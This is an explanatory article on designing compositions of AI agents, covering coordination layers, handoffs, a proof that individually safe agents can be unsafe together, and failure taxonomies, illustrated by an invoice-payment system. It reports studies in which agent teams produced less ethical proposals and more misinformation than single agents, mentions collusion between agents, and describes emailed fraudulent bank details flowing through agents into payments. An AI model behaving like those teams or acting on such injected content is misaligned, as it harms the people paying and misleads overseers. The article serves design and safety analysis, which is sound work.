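# Designing how AI agents are combined

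## What there is to design when agents are combined

A multi-agent system is software in which several AI agents work on one task or on connected tasks. Companies and researchers build such systems for programming, web research, financial analysis and office work, usually hoping that several agents can divide a job too large or too varied for one. Whoever builds one has to decide what each agent receives from the others, who makes the final decision, and what happens when an agent fails. Often the developer just connects the agents and leaves these decisions to prompts, default settings and chance, which is *ad hoc assembly*. The alternative is to design the *composition*, meaning the agents together with the rules by which they interact.

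### Agents, tools, contexts and handoffs

Anthropic's Hannah Moran defined agents as "models using tools in a loop" at one of the company's developer conferences, and the programmer Simon Willison (2025) accepted her definition. The model is a large language model, a program that produces text in response to text. A tool is software that the model can call by writing a request, for example to search the web, query a database or transfer money. An agent is a language model that works towards a goal in repeated steps, using tools and reacting to what they return.

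OpenAI's *Running agents*, a page of documentation for the company's developer toolkit, gives the loop step by step. The program sends the model its current input. If the model returns a final answer, the loop ends. If the model requests tools, the program runs them, appends the results to the input and calls the model again. A turn limit stops an agent that never reaches an answer. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, write the same loop in symbols. At step t the agent has a history h(t), which begins as the task description. The model selects an action, a(t) = π(h(t)), the environment returns an observation, o(t) = E(a(t)), and the program appends both:

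h(t+1) = h(t) ⊕ (a(t), o(t)).

When the history outgrows the amount of text the model can take in, the program cuts it.

That history, together with any standing instructions, makes up the agent's *context*, which is the text a model has before it when it takes a step. The model has only this text and its training to work from. Contexts fill up quickly. Anthropic's *How and when to use subagents in Claude Code* explains that every file an agent reads and every tangent it abandons stays in the context, slowing responses and raising costs. A growing context can also make a long-running agent less reliable. This loss of reliability is the *attention tax*.

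One remedy is to pass part of the work to another agent. The point at which this happens is called a *handoff*, and it usually comes with a summary. The *handoff tax* is the reliability lost when the summary leaves something out. OpenAI's *Handoffs* describes a handoff as a tool that an agent can call. When a customer-service agent calls "transfer_to_refund_agent", the refund agent takes over the conversation. OpenAI's *Orchestration and handoffs* contrasts this with using an agent as a tool, in which a manager agent calls a specialist for a limited job and keeps responsibility for the reply.

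A composition of agents differs from one agent with many tools because it has more than one place where a model makes choices. Kim and colleagues define a single-agent system as having one "reasoning locus", meaning that all perception, planning and action run through one loop under one instance of a model, however many tools it has and however often it reviews its own work. A currency converter does not add a locus, because it carries out a fixed procedure, but a specialist agent does, even if the manager agent calls it in the same way. The specialist's model interprets the request, chooses its own steps from its own context, and writes an answer that the manager's model must then interpret.

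### An invoice system that nobody designed

Suppose a company automates its payments to suppliers. A reader agent opens suppliers' emails and extracts the amount, the due date and the bank account. A ledger agent compares each invoice with purchase orders and earlier payments in the accounts. A payment agent instructs the bank. Three employees built the three agents in different months, and each agent did well on its own test cases. Someone then joined them by adding a line to the reader agent's prompt telling it to pass finished invoices to the ledger agent, and a similar line to the ledger agent's prompt naming the payment agent. The joined agents processed the first week's invoices successfully.

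*Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Nechepurenko and Shuvalov, 2026) divides a multi-agent system into three layers, which can be used to list what the company left open. The *information layer* holds the data, tools and documents that agents can use, which here are the mailbox, the accounts and the bank connection. The *agent layer* holds the inner workings of each agent, typically a model and a prompt describing its role. The *coordination layer* sits between them and fixes which agents exist, who may message whom, who decides, and how results are merged. It refers to agents only by their interfaces, so the company could replace the model behind the ledger agent without changing the coordination layer.

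Nechepurenko and Shuvalov consider the separation meaningful only to the extent that one layer can be held fixed while another is varied, as they did in a forecasting experiment with a single model and a single set of tools. In practice the layers are less independent than the diagram suggests. Orogat, Rostam and Mansour (2026), in *Architectural Design, Not Only Model Intelligence, Governs Multi-Agent LLM Performance*, compared toolkits for building such systems and found that choosing a toolkit fixes several design choices at once. A message from one agent is also information for the next, so changing who writes to whom changes the information each agent has. The scheme is therefore more useful as a checklist than as a set of independent parts.

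The information layer already has defaults. If a developer defines a subagent (a helper that a main agent starts for a subtask) in Anthropic's toolkit without listing its tools, the subagent gets every tool available to subagents. In the invoice system, this could give the agent that reads strangers' emails access to the bank connection.

### The seven elements of the coordination layer

Nechepurenko and Shuvalov break the coordination layer into seven elements. Each element takes a value as soon as the system runs, even though the company in the example chose none of them deliberately.

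The design starts with a list of the agents and the format of each one's input and output. An *interface contract* would state what the ledger agent may assume about its input and what it guarantees about its output. The company wrote none, so the amounts from the reader agent sometimes include tax and sometimes don't. The toolkit also affects what each agent receives. OpenAI's passes on the raw transcript by default, so the payment agent would receive the supplier's email word for word. Anthropic's starts an ordinary subagent with a fresh context, and the only content it receives from its parent is the prompt the parent writes, so the parent could leave out a supplier's notice of a changed bank account. Toolkit updates can change these defaults, which changes a company's handoffs even if it hasn't edited its own code. According to OpenAI's *Release process/changelog*, version 0.6.0 of the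 toolkit began to pack the earlier conversation into a single message at each handoff, and version 0.7.0 turned that behaviour off again.

*Topology* is the pattern of permitted messages. Formally, it is a directed graph whose nodes are agents and whose edges (u, v) each permit agent u to address agent v. The company intends work to pass from reader to ledger to payment, but the software may not enforce that order. In the toolkit that Google's *Multi-Agent Systems in ADK* describes, a model can transfer work by naming the target agent, and the permitted targets can include siblings under the same parent. With that setting, the reader agent can send an invoice straight to payment and skip reconciliation. In benchmark tasks where many agents had to coordinate by messages, Orogat and colleagues saw success fall from above 90% to below 30% when the topology did not suit the task. They ran each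 configuration only once, so the exact figures deserve some caution, though the gap is wide.

Designing *authority* means specifying who or what decides each kind of question: where a subtask goes, whether an intermediate result is acceptable, and what the final answer is. The decider can be one agent or a rule such as a vote. Two systems with the same topology can assign authority differently, since the same links can serve a planner that gives orders or a group of equals that criticise each other's drafts. In the invoice system, the ledger agent may remark that an invoice exceeds its purchase order by 500 euros. Nobody decided whether that remark blocks the payment, so the outcome depends on how the payment agent's model interprets it. *Delegation* means giving another agent a task together with some authority to carry it out. The line added to the ledger agent's prompt delegated authority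 to spend money.

Orogat and colleagues sort toolkits by whether this control lies with the developer in advance, the agents while they run, or a shared environment through which every action passes. They built the same trip planner in all three ways, with the same four roles and the same older model (GPT-4o mini). When the developer fixed the route, the planner made four calls to the model and used 138 tokens of input (a token is a word or part of one). When agents delegated to one another, it made seven calls and used 2,677 tokens. The environment version made four calls and used 296 tokens. Part of the difference comes from the toolkit they used for delegation, which makes an extra model call for every tool result.

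*Timing* has three usual forms. Agents can act whenever a message arrives, all together in rounds, or each at its own pace. Anthropic's toolkit runs subagents in the background by default, and the main agent waits for a report only when its next action needs it. If a main agent launched reconciliation and then turned to payment, it would wait for the reconciliation report only if it judged that payment needed it. A developer who anticipates this can ask for the wait in the prompt.

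*Aggregation* is the rule that turns several agents' outputs into one result. For numerical estimates, it might be a mean, a median, a weighted mean or a choice by one agent. Averaging lets independent errors cancel, while selecting one output can pick an outlier. Suppose the reader agent extracts 4,800 euros and the ledger agent finds an order for 4,300. Without a rule, the bank receives whichever figure the last agent happens to pass on. A simpler version of this problem arises when agents running in parallel race to write to the same entry in a shared store of values, so Google advises developers to give each agent its own entry.

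A *stopping rule* ends the run after a set number of rounds, on agreement within some tolerance, or when time or money runs out. Strands Agents, a toolkit from Amazon's cloud division, by default limits a group of agents that pass work among themselves to 20 handoffs, 20 iterations and 15 minutes. If an invoice has no order number, the ledger agent might return it to the reader agent, which finds nothing new and sends it back, until the run ends at the limit with the invoice unpaid and perhaps nobody informed. Anthropic's toolkit has a more helpful default. It marks a subagent's output as partial when the subagent reaches its turn limit, so the main agent can tell that the work is unfinished.

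The *handling of failures* determines what happens when agents time out, return malformed output or keep disagreeing. The system can retry with a corrected prompt, use a preset value, continue without the agent, or abort. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov observe that this element is typically left implicit, and an update can change it too. Version 0.8.0 of OpenAI's toolkit changed the default for certain locally run tools so that a failing tool can return an error message to the model instead of stopping the whole run. If the accounts database goes down, the old default halts the invoice system and someone notices. With the new default, the ledger agent may write that it could not verify the invoice and pass it along anyway.

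Writing down the seven values helps the company attribute each payment to a particular agent acting under a particular delegation, though the values themselves may still be bad choices. The company also needs the *trace*, the full record of a run with its messages, tool calls and outputs, and *provenance*, the record of where a piece of information or an instruction came from. When a supplier disputes a transfer in March, the company can use those records to check whether the account number came from its own files or from an email.

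### Five common arrangements

Most compositions are variations on a few patterns, and the single agent belongs on the list as the baseline for the rest.

- A single agent does the whole job in one loop with one context.
- Independent agents work on the same task or on parts of it without exchanging messages, and a final step combines their outputs.
- In an orchestrator-with-workers arrangement, one agent, the *orchestrator*, divides the task, gives the parts to other agents and combines their results.
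- Peers exchange messages directly and revise their answers over several rounds, with no agent in charge.
- A pipeline passes work through fixed stages, each of which starts from the output of the stage before.

The owners of the invoice system think it is a pipeline. Real systems also mix the patterns, for example by letting an orchestrator's workers message one another.

As agents are added, the number of links grows much faster in some arrangements than in others. Ten workers under an orchestrator need ten connections, while ten peers who can all message each other have 90 ordered pairs of sender and receiver. If each agent takes up to k steps, Kim and colleagues put the number of model calls on the order of k for a single agent, nk for n independent agents, rnk for n agents under an orchestrator that runs r rounds, and dnk for n peers who debate for d rounds.

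Kim and colleagues also distinguish communication, which is passing messages, from coordination, which is directing who does what. An orchestrator coordinates when it splits the task and checks progress, and its workers communicate when they send back findings. Peers use the same exchange to communicate and coordinate, which makes it harder to tell afterwards who steered the group towards an answer.

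A pattern's name leaves much of the coordination layer unspecified. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov treat two peer arrangements as separate designs. In one, the agents criticise each other for a fixed number of rounds. In the other, they continue until their answers nearly agree or the rounds run out. The main difference is the stopping rule, but the authors expected the second design to pull varied opinions towards a single value that is often poorly chosen.

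### What is older than language models

Computer scientists worked on coordination long before language models existed. In the actor model, which Carl Hewitt and colleagues published in 1973, every computing unit is a closed box that only reacts to messages. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov take their view of agents directly from this model. David Gelernter's Linda, from 1985, replaced direct messages with a shared "tuple space". One program leaves a record there and another retrieves it by its content, so neither needs the other's name. Google's shared store of values resembles this. Process algebras, such as Tony Hoare's CSP and Robin Milner's π-calculus, are formal languages for describing programs that run at the same time and exchange messages. Later researchers designed communication languages specifically for software agents.

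Much of this carries over, including the ideas of topology and timing, but Nechepurenko and Shuvalov identify three assumptions that fail when the components are language models.

Agents built on language models do not behave repeatably. A model's output is a sample from a probability distribution, so the same invoice can produce different messages on Monday and Tuesday, and a statement about what the system does holds only on average. The contrast with older theory is less sharp than claimed, since CSP has an operator for choices an outside observer cannot predict. But that operator records only which outcomes are possible and omits how likely each one is, which matters most for a payment system.

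In much conventional software, messages are typed, so a program that expects a number rejects a sentence. Agents mostly exchange natural language, and a receiver can only count on messages usually being close to the expected form. A developer can check the output and ask the model to try again, but the check happens after the message is written and covers only its form.

The assumption of stable meaning is the hardest to replace. In older systems a message was either right or wrong, but when language models pass messages to each other, the meaning can change in small steps, none of which looks like an error. Suppose a supplier writes that the delivery was short and that both sides have agreed on a reduced payment. The reader agent summarizes this as "payment agreed after query about delivery". The ledger agent finds a matching order and shortens the summary to "query resolved, approved".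 The payment agent then transfers the full amount, even though every message would pass a format check.

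## Why checking each agent separately is not enough

Separate tests would probably have missed that wrong payment, because each agent responded reasonably to the message it received. Failures like this can happen because the properties of a whole system do not follow from the properties of its parts. The connections between the parts also help determine what the system does. Whoever joins the parts chooses those connections, even if unknowingly, so they should choose them deliberately.

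The claim that a system can lack a property that each of its agents has is mathematically proven for one kind of safety, and experiments support it for some other properties. It is hard to deny that every combination of agents connects them in some way. The advice to choose those connections knowingly is a practical judgement, because design takes time and designers make mistakes.

### How two safe agents can be unsafe together

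*Safety is Non-Compositional* (Spera, 2026) describes a system as a set of capabilities, drawn as points, and a set of rules that connect them. A capability is anything the system can do, such as reading a mailbox or transferring money. A rule S → T means that a system with all the capabilities in S also gains those in T. Because a rule can require several capabilities at once, the points and rules form a *directed hypergraph*. An arrow in an ordinary graph can only show that one capability is enough to produce another.

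The *closure* of a starting set A, written cl(A), contains everything the system can eventually do if it starts with the capabilities in A. The computation begins with A and applies the rules again and again:

C(0) = A

C(i+1) = C(i) ∪ every T for which some rule S → T has S ⊆ C(i)

The process ends when a pass adds nothing new. Spera's example is a travel-booking system that starts with two of its 12 capabilities, interpreting a request and retrieving the customer's profile. On the first pass, interpreting the request unlocks flight search, hotel search and a visa check. On the second, the profile and the two searches together unlock price comparison. The third pass adds flight and hotel booking, and the fourth adds an itinerary, insurance and local recommendations. On the fifth, the two bookings and the insurance together unlock a discounted package, which completes the 12.

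Safety is defined relative to a chosen set F of forbidden capabilities. A set A is safe if its closure contains none of them, that is, if cl(A) ∩ F = ∅. The theorem is that there are safe sets A and B whose union A ∪ B is unsafe. The proof needs only three capabilities, u, v and f, where f is forbidden, and one rule, {u, v} → {f}. If A = {u} and B = {v}, the rule cannot fire from either set alone, so cl(A) = {u} and cl(B) = {v}, and both sets are safe. But their union contains both u and v, so the rule fires and cl(A ∪ B) = {u, v, f}.

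In the invoice system, the ledger agent can edit a supplier's bank details (u), because reconciliation sometimes involves correcting supplier records. The payment agent can pay any supplier on the company's list (v). Someone testing the ledger agent correctly finds that it cannot move money, and someone testing the payment agent correctly finds that it pays only suppliers on the list. Once the company joins the agents, the ledger agent can enter a fraudulent account number and the payment agent can send money to that account, which nobody has verified (f).

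Testing the agents in pairs may not be enough either. Suppose the company restricts the ledger agent so that it can change bank details only to a number that another agent supplies. An agent that reads strangers' emails can pass it an account number from one of them, which puts a stranger's account on the supplier list. A third agent, which can pay listed suppliers, can then make the forbidden payment.

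| Agents in the system | What the rules add | Can it pay an unverified account? |
|---|---|---|
| Reader and ledger | A stranger's account on the supplier list | No |
| Reader and payment | Nothing | No |
| Ledger and payment | Nothing | No |
| All three | A stranger's account on the list, then payment to it | Yes |

Two agents that are each safe alone can be unsafe together only if some rule has more than one precondition. If every rule had a single precondition, each capability in the closure of A ∪ B would trace back through a chain of rules to one starting capability in A or B, so one of the agents could have reached it alone. Then cl(A ∪ B) = cl(A) ∪ cl(B), and the union of two safe sets would always be safe.

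The company can also use the closure to check a proposed combination. It pools the agents' capabilities, applies the rules and looks for anything forbidden. With n capabilities and m rules of at most k preconditions each, the time grows roughly as n + mk, so the check is quick for an office system. The company can then prevent a dangerous combination by withdrawing a permission, such as the ledger agent's permission to edit bank details.

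### What the proof assumes

Spera calls the basic fact "not a new mathematical observation". Logicians worked out how such rules behave in the 1970s, and security researchers have long studied attackers who combine permissions that are harmless separately. Spera (2026), in *Capability Safety as Datalog*, shows that the model is equivalent to a simple form of Datalog, an established language for querying databases. A joint precondition causes the problem only if it leads to something forbidden and its parts are spread across agents that are safe separately, so Spera's claim in that paper that any system with joint preconditions will have the problem is too broad.

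Joint preconditions seem to be common. Spera examined 900 records of AI systems using several tools, from two public benchmarks, and found at least one joint precondition in 42.6% of them (95% confidence interval 39.4% to 45.8%). The share was 47.4% in ToolBench, where a program inferred the dependencies, and 36.5% in TaskBench, which comes with dependency labels. Two people who labelled a tenth of the ToolBench records largely agreed with each other, but that does not rule out systematic errors by the program. Spera planned to repeat the count on two more benchmarks but had no results yet. *Capability Safety as Datalog* attributes the same 42.6% to sessions of a telecoms deployment, which contradicts the original account.

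The figure also counts harmless cases, such as booking a trip, which requires both a flight and a hotel. So 42.6% is an estimate of how often the kind of joint requirement that unsafe unions depend on is present, not of how often unsafe unions occur.

Another limit is that capabilities in the model never expire. A company might let the ledger agent edit bank details only on Mondays, and let the payment agent run only on Fridays, after an employee has reviewed the changes. The model would still classify the combination as unsafe.

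The model also does not account for agents that make a system safer. In the model, removing capabilities can only shrink the closure, so every subset of a safe set is safe. Spera (2026), in *From Workflow Automation to Capability Closure*, concludes that removing an agent requires no new safety check. But the ledger agent also catches invoices that match no order. If the company removes it and connects the reader agent directly to payment, the system has fewer capabilities but is more dangerous.

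Finally, someone has to list the rules and apply them correctly. Spera works through a telecoms customer-service system with 12 capabilities and six rules, and reports that its billing, service and payment agents are each safe alone, but by the listed rules all three are unsafe. The billing agent, for example, can interpret a customer's request and look up the customer's record, and under one rule these two capabilities together allow it to read payment data. It can also read billing history, and under another rule payment data and billing history together allow the forbidden bulk export of accounts. A program that applied the rules would have caught this error, but it could not detect a missing rule, which can make an unsafe system look safe.

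Language models may not be much help in writing the rules. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 38 studies, reports that on one benchmark only 24.8% to 34.2% of models' translations from ordinary language into a formal planning language had the right meaning. The newest models may do better.

Spera also has a commercial interest in the method, and discloses in a footnote that a provisional patent covers it. The net gain projected in the customer-service paper is $20.7 million a year for a large telecoms company, and more than half of it comes from an untested assumption about keeping customers. None of this affects the three-capability proof, which takes a minute to check, but the surrounding claims need more care. For example, Spera wrongly states that it is coNP-complete to decide whether a set is minimally unsafe (unsafe as it stands, but safe if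 any one member is removed), which would mean that no fast method is known. Deciding this takes only one closure computation for the whole set and one for each member left out.

### Conduct and performance

The theorem covers what agents are able to do. Builders also care whether agents behave well and complete their tasks, and the evidence on those questions comes from experiments. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) lists risks that can be absent when agents run alone, including collusion, spreading failures and leaks of information between contexts.

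In *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave the same 12 business tasks to single agents and to teams of agents, all running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1. Ten tasks asked for consulting proposals in areas where US agencies had penalised real companies, and two asked for software. The teams did better on the business goals and worse on ethics. A language model scored the ethics of the consulting proposals from 0 to 1, using a rubric adapted from Anthropic's published principles for Claude, and the teams scored about 0.48 lower. About a fifth of that gap arose because single agents refused more often and a refusal counted as perfectly ethical. Human raters who judged 74 of the proposals without knowing their origin also preferred the single agents, by 0.72 to 0.38.

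The gap between teams and single agents depends on the model. When Shen and colleagues switched to the newer Opus 4.5, the gap almost disappeared in the consulting tasks and in a task about treating hospital patients. It stayed the same size in a task about recommending news articles, where teams still recommended more misinformation than single agents. Two OpenAI models showed no general gap. Separate testing may be good enough for some models and tasks, but a builder cannot tell which ones without testing the team too.

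Improvements to a system can also fail to combine. In *When Jev Helps and Hurts*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) transferred selected decisions in an agent's workflow from the main model to Jev, a specialised model that answers with a choice or a probability. One test used ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks such as cleaning a knife and putting it on a countertop. The main model, GPT-5.4 mini, completed 79.85% of 134 tasks by itself. Success rose to 89.55% when Jev decided where to search, and to 97.01% when Jev also decided what to do with an object already in hand. But when Jev decided where to search and whether to pick objects up, success was 82.09%, lower than when it decided only where to search.

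One task shows how delegating the extra decision made the result worse. The agent had to examine an alarm clock under a desk lamp. When only the search decision was delegated, the agent went to the desk, took the clock and switched on the lamp, finishing in three steps. When the pickup decision was delegated too, the agent reached the same desk, but Jev declined to take the clock at all 14 opportunities, and the run ended at the 50-step limit. The search succeeded in both runs, but the second run failed because another component blocked the next action.

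The ALFWorld percentages are weaker evidence against simply adding the separate gains than they seem, because whether the gains add up depends on the baseline. The 79.85% comes from a version in which GPT-5.4 mini saw the full history of each task. In the standard workflow, it saw only the last two steps and completed 96 tasks. Delegating only search added 24 tasks to that total, and delegating only the object-in-hand decision added 8. Adding both gains to 96 predicts 128 completed tasks with both delegated, and the actual number was 130.

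A clearer example comes from OfficeQA Pro, a set of 133 questions about documents, with GPT-6.1 Sol as the main model. It answered 58 correctly without Jev, 63 when Jev judged whether the agent had enough evidence, and 69 when Jev verified the answers, in a version that also recalculated them in code. When Jev did both, it answered 62. Each change helped, but the two together did worse than either did alone. The seven-question difference between 69 and 62 is small, and Wu and colleagues describe their tests of combinations as exploratory.

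These are components of one workflow, not separate agents. Jev has no tools or goal of its own, so the study supports the case for designing multi-agent systems, but only by analogy. The ALFWorld effects were also much smaller with stronger main models. The other five main models stayed above 95% whichever of the two decisions was combined with search.

### The connections always take some form

When agents work one after another, their order can change the result, even if nobody chose it deliberately. Bajaj, Singh and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology*, using 5,760 artificial credit applications and four agents acting as regulator, data scientist, risk manager and consumer advocate. Each agent saw the opinions of those before it, and the last one made the decision. The researchers tried all 24 possible orders while keeping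 the model and prompts fixed. With small models, the approval rate ranged from 67% to above 95%. It was lowest with the risk manager first and highest with the data scientist first. A company that used the order in which the agents were built would get one of these approval rates without knowing about the others.

The experiment varies authority as well as order, because changing the order can change which agent makes the final decision. The size of the effect is also uncertain. Bajaj and colleagues elsewhere give a spread of 59 percentage points for small models, and both 14 and more than 21 for large ones. The models are old, and the applicants are invented.

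An arrangement can still skew decisions when the order of the agents has no effect. This happened when the four agents voted independently and a further agent judged the result. With the smallest model, the judge approved about 98% of all applications, including 95% of those from people with poor credit, so a lender would learn almost nothing from its decisions. A larger model in the same arrangement approved 75% of applicants with poor credit and 90% of those with good credit.

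A builder who accepts a toolkit's defaults is also making a choice. Orogat and colleagues found that, with the same model and task, a request can take from 1.1 to 62 times as long as calling the model directly, depending on how the toolkit organises the work.

Whether builders know enough to choose well is less certain. Before their forecasting experiment, Nechepurenko and Shuvalov wrote down how each of five arrangements would go wrong, and three of the five predictions held. With 100 questions, no difference between any two arrangements was statistically significant after a standard correction for multiple comparisons. Shen and colleagues sampled 90 teams of different sizes and structures and found that structure made little difference to the ethics gap, so changing how the agents were connected would probably not have closed it. They suspect the gap came from how the teams divided the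 work, because constraints that nobody wrote into a subtask tended to be lost.

This weakens the argument for design but doesn't defeat it. Even if the first guess was wrong, a builder who has written down an arrangement can test it, compare it with another and notice when an update changes it. For a low-stakes, reversible job, such as collecting restaurant suggestions, it may be quicker to connect some agents and see what happens. The invoice system sends money to other people's accounts, so its owners risk much more if they learn by letting it fail.

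### Does design remove useful flexibility?

Agents are useful partly because they can handle situations that nobody foresaw. A detailed plan might rule out a good solution that the designer did not think of. If the company fixes every step of invoice processing, the agents may be no better than conventional software when a supplier sends one invoice for three orders.

*Drop the Hierarchy and Roles* (Dochkina, 2026) provides the best evidence for this objection. The experiment covered 25,000 tasks, eight models, eight ways of coordinating, and groups of 4 to 256 agents. The most successful arrangement, in which agents worked in a fixed order but chose their own roles, did 14% better than central coordination. Eight agents invented 5,006 different roles during the experiment, far more than a designer would have listed.

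But that arrangement also did 44% better than full autonomy, and its fixed order was a design decision. Less capable models did better with a rigid structure. The results therefore count against both designing everything in detail and designing nothing. A builder can fix the few connections that matter most and leave the rest to the agents. In the invoice system, the reader agent could work out for itself what an unusual email means, while a change of bank details would always need an employee's confirmation. Dochkina compared the quality of the agents' work, so the experiment doesn't show whether letting agents choose their roles is safe when some roles can spend money.

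### Can anyone design a system with several owners?

Some combinations of agents have no single builder, so nobody can design the whole system. For example, a supplier may use its own agent to send invoices to a company and answer questions about them. The company cannot rewrite that agent's prompt and may not know which tools it has.

The company can still design its own side by deciding which messages it accepts from outside, which of its agents receive them, and what those agents may do in response. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov's approach makes this easier because it specifies coordination without looking inside the agents, although their experiment did not involve agents with different owners.

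In Spera's model, every subset of a safe set is safe, so the company can check the combination without the supplier's cooperation. It can assume that the supplier's agent has every capability a stranger might have, and compute the closure together with its own agents. If the result is safe, it remains safe when the real agent can do less. For instance, the company might assume that the supplier's agent can send a perfectly convincing request to change a bank account. The calculation would then flag the ledger agent's editing power, and the company could require an employee to confirm the change by calling a phone number already on file.

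The more the company assumes an outside agent can do, the fewer useful exchanges this method allows. It also protects only against outcomes the company has listed. A harmful combination may depend on one permission at the company, another at the supplier and a third at the bank. The three would have to show each other what their agents can do in order to find it. A shared protocol can specify how the agents exchange messages, but the owners may still have good commercial reasons to keep their agents' permissions private.

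## How work goes wrong between agents

A system can fail at its ordinary work even when no agent exceeds its permissions. The invoice system might pay a bill twice or leave it unpaid without using any forbidden capability. Researchers who study such failures often start from MAST, the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy, which Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) published in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*

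### Fourteen ways to fail

Expert annotators began with 150 traces and wrote down what went wrong in each, without a fixed list of categories. They grouped and refined their notes until new traces showed no new kinds of failure, a method social scientists call grounded theory. Three annotators then labelled the same traces separately to test the definitions. Their agreement was high (a kappa of 0.88, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). OpenAI's o1 model then applied the definitions to a larger set, after its labels had matched the human ones somewhat less closely (0.77). The resulting dataset covers 1,642 traces from seven frameworks, whose agents wrote software, solved mathematics problems and operated simulated apps.

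The October 2025 version of the paper lists 14 failure modes. Each percentage is a share of all the failures found, and one trace can contain more than one failure.

| Category | Failure mode | Share |
|---|---|---|
| System design (44.2%) | Repeating a finished step | 15.7% |
| | Not recognising when to stop | 12.4% |
| | Disobeying the task's requirements | 11.8% |
| | Losing earlier parts of the conversation | 2.8% |
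| | Disobeying the assigned role | 1.5% |
| Misalignment between agents (32.3%) | Acting against one's own stated reasoning | 13.2% |
| | Drifting off the task | 7.4% |
| | Not asking for clarification | 6.8% |
| | Restarting the conversation | 2.2% |
| | Ignoring another agent's input | 1.9% |
| | Withholding information | 0.85% |
| Verification (23.5%) | Verifying incorrectly | 9.1% |
| | Verifying partly or not at all | 8.2% |
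| | Ending too early | 6.2% |

An earlier version of the MAST paper put the three categories at 41.8%, 36.9% and 21.3%. Those figures still appear in other papers, including *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) and Acharya's *Semantic Consensus* (2026). Acharya also describes the MAST paper's failure rates, which range from 41% to 86.7%, as coming from production systems, but they come from benchmark tasks.

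The category names suggest causes that the labels can't establish. Repeating a finished step counts as a system design failure, but a single agent working alone can do the same, so that category's 44.2% share is not the proportion of failures that a better design would have prevented. Misalignment between agents includes cases where one agent acts against its own reasoning, as when the payment agent writes that an invoice should wait and then pays it. Without those cases, the category's share falls from 32.3% to 19.1%.

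*EAIR* (Ma, Shukla and colleagues, 2026), a study of agents in company workflows, sets a stricter standard. It counts a problem as an interaction failure only if the trace shows where the roles interacted, how that interaction contributed to the problem, and which of the organisation's rules it broke.

The shares are also a limited guide for builders today, because Cemri and colleagues used GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and other models of that age, and newer models may fail in different proportions.

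### The username nobody passed on

In one trace from AppWorld, a simulated collection of everyday apps, a supervisor agent told a phone agent to log in with the user's email address. The phone agent had read in the app's documentation that the username had to be a phone number, but it didn't tell the supervisor. It tried the email address and the login failed. The supervisor didn't ask what the app required, and the task failed after several more exchanges.

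The phone agent withheld information, the rarest failure mode in the list, and the supervisor failed to ask for clarification, which is eight times as common. Either agent could have prevented the failure with one sentence. An interface contract stating the username format would have supplied the missing information, as would a rule that every report of a failed login must quote the requirement that was not met. Cemri and colleagues doubt that message formats alone can prevent such failures, because agents are also bad at judging what other agents need to know.

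Verification can fail even when a system has an agent assigned to it. ChatDev, a framework that imitates a software company, produced a chess program that did not follow the rules of chess but passed review, because the reviewers checked superficial matters such as whether the code compiled. In the invoice system, a ledger agent could make the same mistake if it confirmed that every field of an invoice was filled in but did not compare the amount with the purchase order.

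### Changing who has the final say

ChatDev's agents play roles such as chief executive, chief product officer, programmer and tester. In some runs, the product officer ended a discussion with the chief executive before they had dealt with all the requirements. Cemri and colleagues changed the prompts so that only the senior agent could end a conversation. With the same model and user requests, the success rate on a set of programming tasks rose from 25.0% to 34.4%.

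This result is thin evidence for the value of design, though advocates often find it useful because the improvement came without a better model. The gain was three tasks, from 8 successes to 11 out of 32. The researchers also told the reviewer and the tester to look harder for unusual cases, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of that instruction from the effect of the change in authority.

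A larger redesign did better. It sent work back for revision until the agent playing the technology officer confirmed that the programmer had dealt with every review, or until the work reached a maximum number of rounds. ChatDev then completed 13 of the 32 tasks, still fewer than half. On an easier programming benchmark, where ChatDev already solved about 90% of problems, both changes made little difference. In a separate mathematics system, a new arrangement of agents helped with GPT-4o but hardly at all with GPT-4.

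Cemri and colleagues conclude that isolated fixes often fall short and that reliable systems need several structural changes together. The numbers are consistent with that but do not show that a more thorough redesign would have solved the remaining tasks. This suggests that the company with the invoice system should settle who can release a payment, because doing so takes little effort, but should not expect this alone to make the system reliable.

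### Which failures persist

MAST is less helpful when agents debate and settle on a wrong answer. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov compared failures in their forecasting experiment with MAST's failure modes, and two cases fitted. In one, criticism from peers eliminated a correct minority view. In the other, the later stages of a pipeline gave a confident probability without checking that the earlier stages had found any real evidence. A third case, in which agents converged on a midpoint, had no clear counterpart in MAST.

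Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, built a taxonomy of how debates between agents fail. They ran 7,300 tasks, 3,543 of which ended with a wrong answer, and classified the failures in the 3,211 of those debates that lasted more than one round. In 94.9% of the classified debates, the group failed to correct a mistake, which the taxonomy calls a failure of recovery. Failures of consensus, such as agreeing too early, appeared in 83.4%.

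The first figure partly reflects the choice of debates, since a group that ends with a wrong answer has not corrected it. The comparison with 500 successful debates is more informative, because the model that labelled the errors was not told which debates had succeeded. At least one error appeared in 91.2% of the successful debates, and reasoning errors were equally common in failed and successful debates, at 35%. The debates differed in what happened after the errors. Agents agreed too early in 71% of the failed debates and 20% of the successful ones, and they kept a wrong framing of the question in 60% and 8%, respectively.

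In one study, debate between agents mostly preserved the initial majority's view. Groups that began with a correct majority kept the right answer about 90% of the time, while groups that began with a wrong majority reached the right answer about a third of the time. Two agents that have agreed to pay an invoice could therefore overrule a ledger agent that correctly objects to it.

Reorganising the agents did little to help. Increasing a team from three agents to seven did not significantly reduce failures, and assigning explicit roles had no detectable effect. A hierarchy stopped groups from alternating between answers but did not make them right more often. Letting agents look up evidence had a much larger effect, cutting the failure rate on two sets of questions from 74.6% to 36.4%. These findings suggest that reorganising the agents is unlikely to repair a weak system, but that it still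 matters which evidence each agent can consult before the group commits to an answer. All the debating agents ran on open-weight models, some of them very small, so stronger models might benefit more from roles or hierarchy.

Long debates can also drift away from the original problem. In *Stay Focused* (2026), eight experts examined 170 debates that had drifted. The most common causes were a lack of progress (35%), poor feedback (26%) and a lack of clarity (25%).

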